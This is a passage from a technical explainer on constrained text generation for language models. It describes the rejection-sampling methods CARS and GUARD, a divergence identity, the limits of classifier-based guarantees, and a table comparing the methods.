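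This is only an average, and the number of attempts has no upper limit. About 5% of the time, the two-word example takes more than 50 attempts. Real constraints can be much harder to meet. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), only 2 of 500 texts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 followed the required grammar, or about 250 attempts per success. A program with a deadline keeps the guarantee only if it can return nothing when time runs out.

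Parys and colleagues reduce the waste with CARS, a method that records every invalid next token at each prefix it visits and subtracts their probability from later draws. Suppose the first attempt in the two-word example starts with A. CARS then records all the violating words after A, which account for 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 of the total probability. Removing them raises the chance that the next attempt complies from 5.9% to 54%. After CARS has also visited B, every attempt complies. The accepted texts still follow the target distribution, because CARS removes only texts that the checker would have rejected.

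CARS needed 183 attempts on average to collect 100 different molecules in a standard chemical notation, while plain rejection sampling needed 793. For the SQL questions, CARS needed 1.11 attempts per query, compared with 2.06 for rejection sampling, and 57.8% of the CARS queries returned the right result.

CARS helps much less when violations come late and have no common prefix. If a particular token must appear at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of 19-token prefixes. On one task, writing test files for a database program, no exact method got 100 valid files from either Qwen model within 2,000 attempts.

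### GUARD

GUARD, a method from Kim and colleagues, speeds up rejection sampling by training a copy of the base model to meet the constraint more often. It then samples from this copy, called the *proposal*, and discards any output that fails the checker. By the impossibility theorem, the proposal cannot in general match the target distribution, but the checker still guarantees that every output GUARD returns meets the constraint.

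The accepted texts may still be distorted, and Kim and colleagues prove exactly how this relates to speed. Let q be the proposal, q′ the distribution of its accepted texts and p\* the target distribution. Then

KL(p\*‖q) = KL(p\*‖q′) − log(acceptance rate)

The first term on the right measures the remaining distortion, and the second measures wasted attempts. Neither can be negative, so bringing the proposal closer to the target limits both. If the proposal is the base model, there is no distortion, and the second term accounts for the whole divergence.

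The identity applies to any proposal, including a base model steered by GeDi, FUDGE or NADO. In the earlier two-word example with an imperfect guide, 11.8% of the steered texts violated the constraint. Discarding them guarantees that every accepted text meets the constraint, and takes 1.13 attempts per accepted text instead of 17. But it also lowers the share of texts that begin with A from 15.3% to 5.8%, because most of the discarded texts began with A. The divergence on the left side of the identity is 0.1833, of which 0.0578 comes from distortion and 0.1255 from wasted attempts.

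To train the proposal, GUARD repeatedly samples from it and reinforces the texts that pass, giving more weight to those it produces too rarely compared with the target. Kim and colleagues start by prompting the model to comply, so that the first batches contain enough successes. They tested the method on the two rare constraints described earlier:

| Constraint | Base model | Acceptance rate, base model | Acceptance rate, GUARD | Average attempts, before and after |
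|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | Gemma 2B | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 and 2.4 |
| Happy ending to a sad story | GPT-2 | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 and 3.3 |

Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate without any training, but it made the texts less varied. Prompted outputs tended to put "amazing" near the beginning, whereas the target distribution and GUARD spread it fairly evenly through the text. The outputs of filtered prompting were also more similar to one another, scoring 0.488 on a similarity measure, compared with 0.372 for GUARD and 0.365 for the target distribution.

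GUARD needs a new proposal for each constraint. Training used 800,000 sampled texts for the keyword proposal and up to 1.5 million for the story proposal. With 800,000 samples, plain rejection sampling could have produced about 1,800 texts that met the keyword constraint, so GUARD is worth training only for someone who needs more than that.

### A guarantee covers only the checker's verdict

For toxicity or tone, even a method that always enforces its constraint guarantees only that a classifier approved the text. Suppose that 3% of a model's texts are toxic, and the classifier rejects 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. After rejection sampling, the compliance rate measured by that classifier is 100%, but about one text in 300 is still toxic. An automaton can't guarantee harmless text either, because an insult written in harmless words gets past a list of banned insults.

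An output can meet a formal constraint and still be invalid or wrong. Every molecule that Parys and colleagues collected followed their grammar, but standard chemistry software could read only about 87% of those from CARS. Zhang and colleagues applied Ctrl-G to 293 school mathematics problems where Tulu 2's solutions had left out some of the given numbers. Forcing the model to use every number raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3%, so most answers were still wrong.

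The table compares the methods. "Any checker" includes classifiers, and the costs leave out one-time training unless the table mentions it:

| Method | Constraints accepted | Retraining for a new constraint | Guarantee | Distortion | Cost of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, FUDGE, NADO | Anything with labelled texts or a checker | New guide for each new family | No | Depends on the guide's errors | Runs of the guide at every token |
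| TRACE | Attributes that single tokens reveal | Seconds | No | Depends on the classifier and hidden Markov model | Small calculation at every token |
| Ordinary masking | Rules that a program can check token by token | None | Only if the text finishes in time | Often large | About 1.1 times the base model |
| Budgeted masking | Finite automata | None | Yes | Often large | About 1.1 times |
| SHIM | Grammars | Minutes for each grammar | Same as its mask | Usually smaller than masking | At most 1.25 times masking |
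| GeLaTo | Keywords | None | Yes | Depends on the hidden Markov model | Roughly doubles with each keyword |
| Ctrl-G | Deterministic finite automata | None | Yes | Depends on the hidden Markov model | Grows with the automaton |
| Budgeted masking with a hidden Markov model and particles | Finite automata | None | Yes | Shrinks as particles increase | 3.1 to 10.2 times, for each particle |
| Rejection sampling | Any checker | None | Yes, but with no time limit | None | One divided by the satisfaction probability |
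| CARS | Any checker, but faster only if prefixes can fail early | None | Yes, but with no time limit | None | Up to 4.3 times fewer attempts for molecules |
| GUARD | Any checker | New proposal | Yes, but with no time limit | Small in tests | 2.4 to 3.3 attempts in tests |
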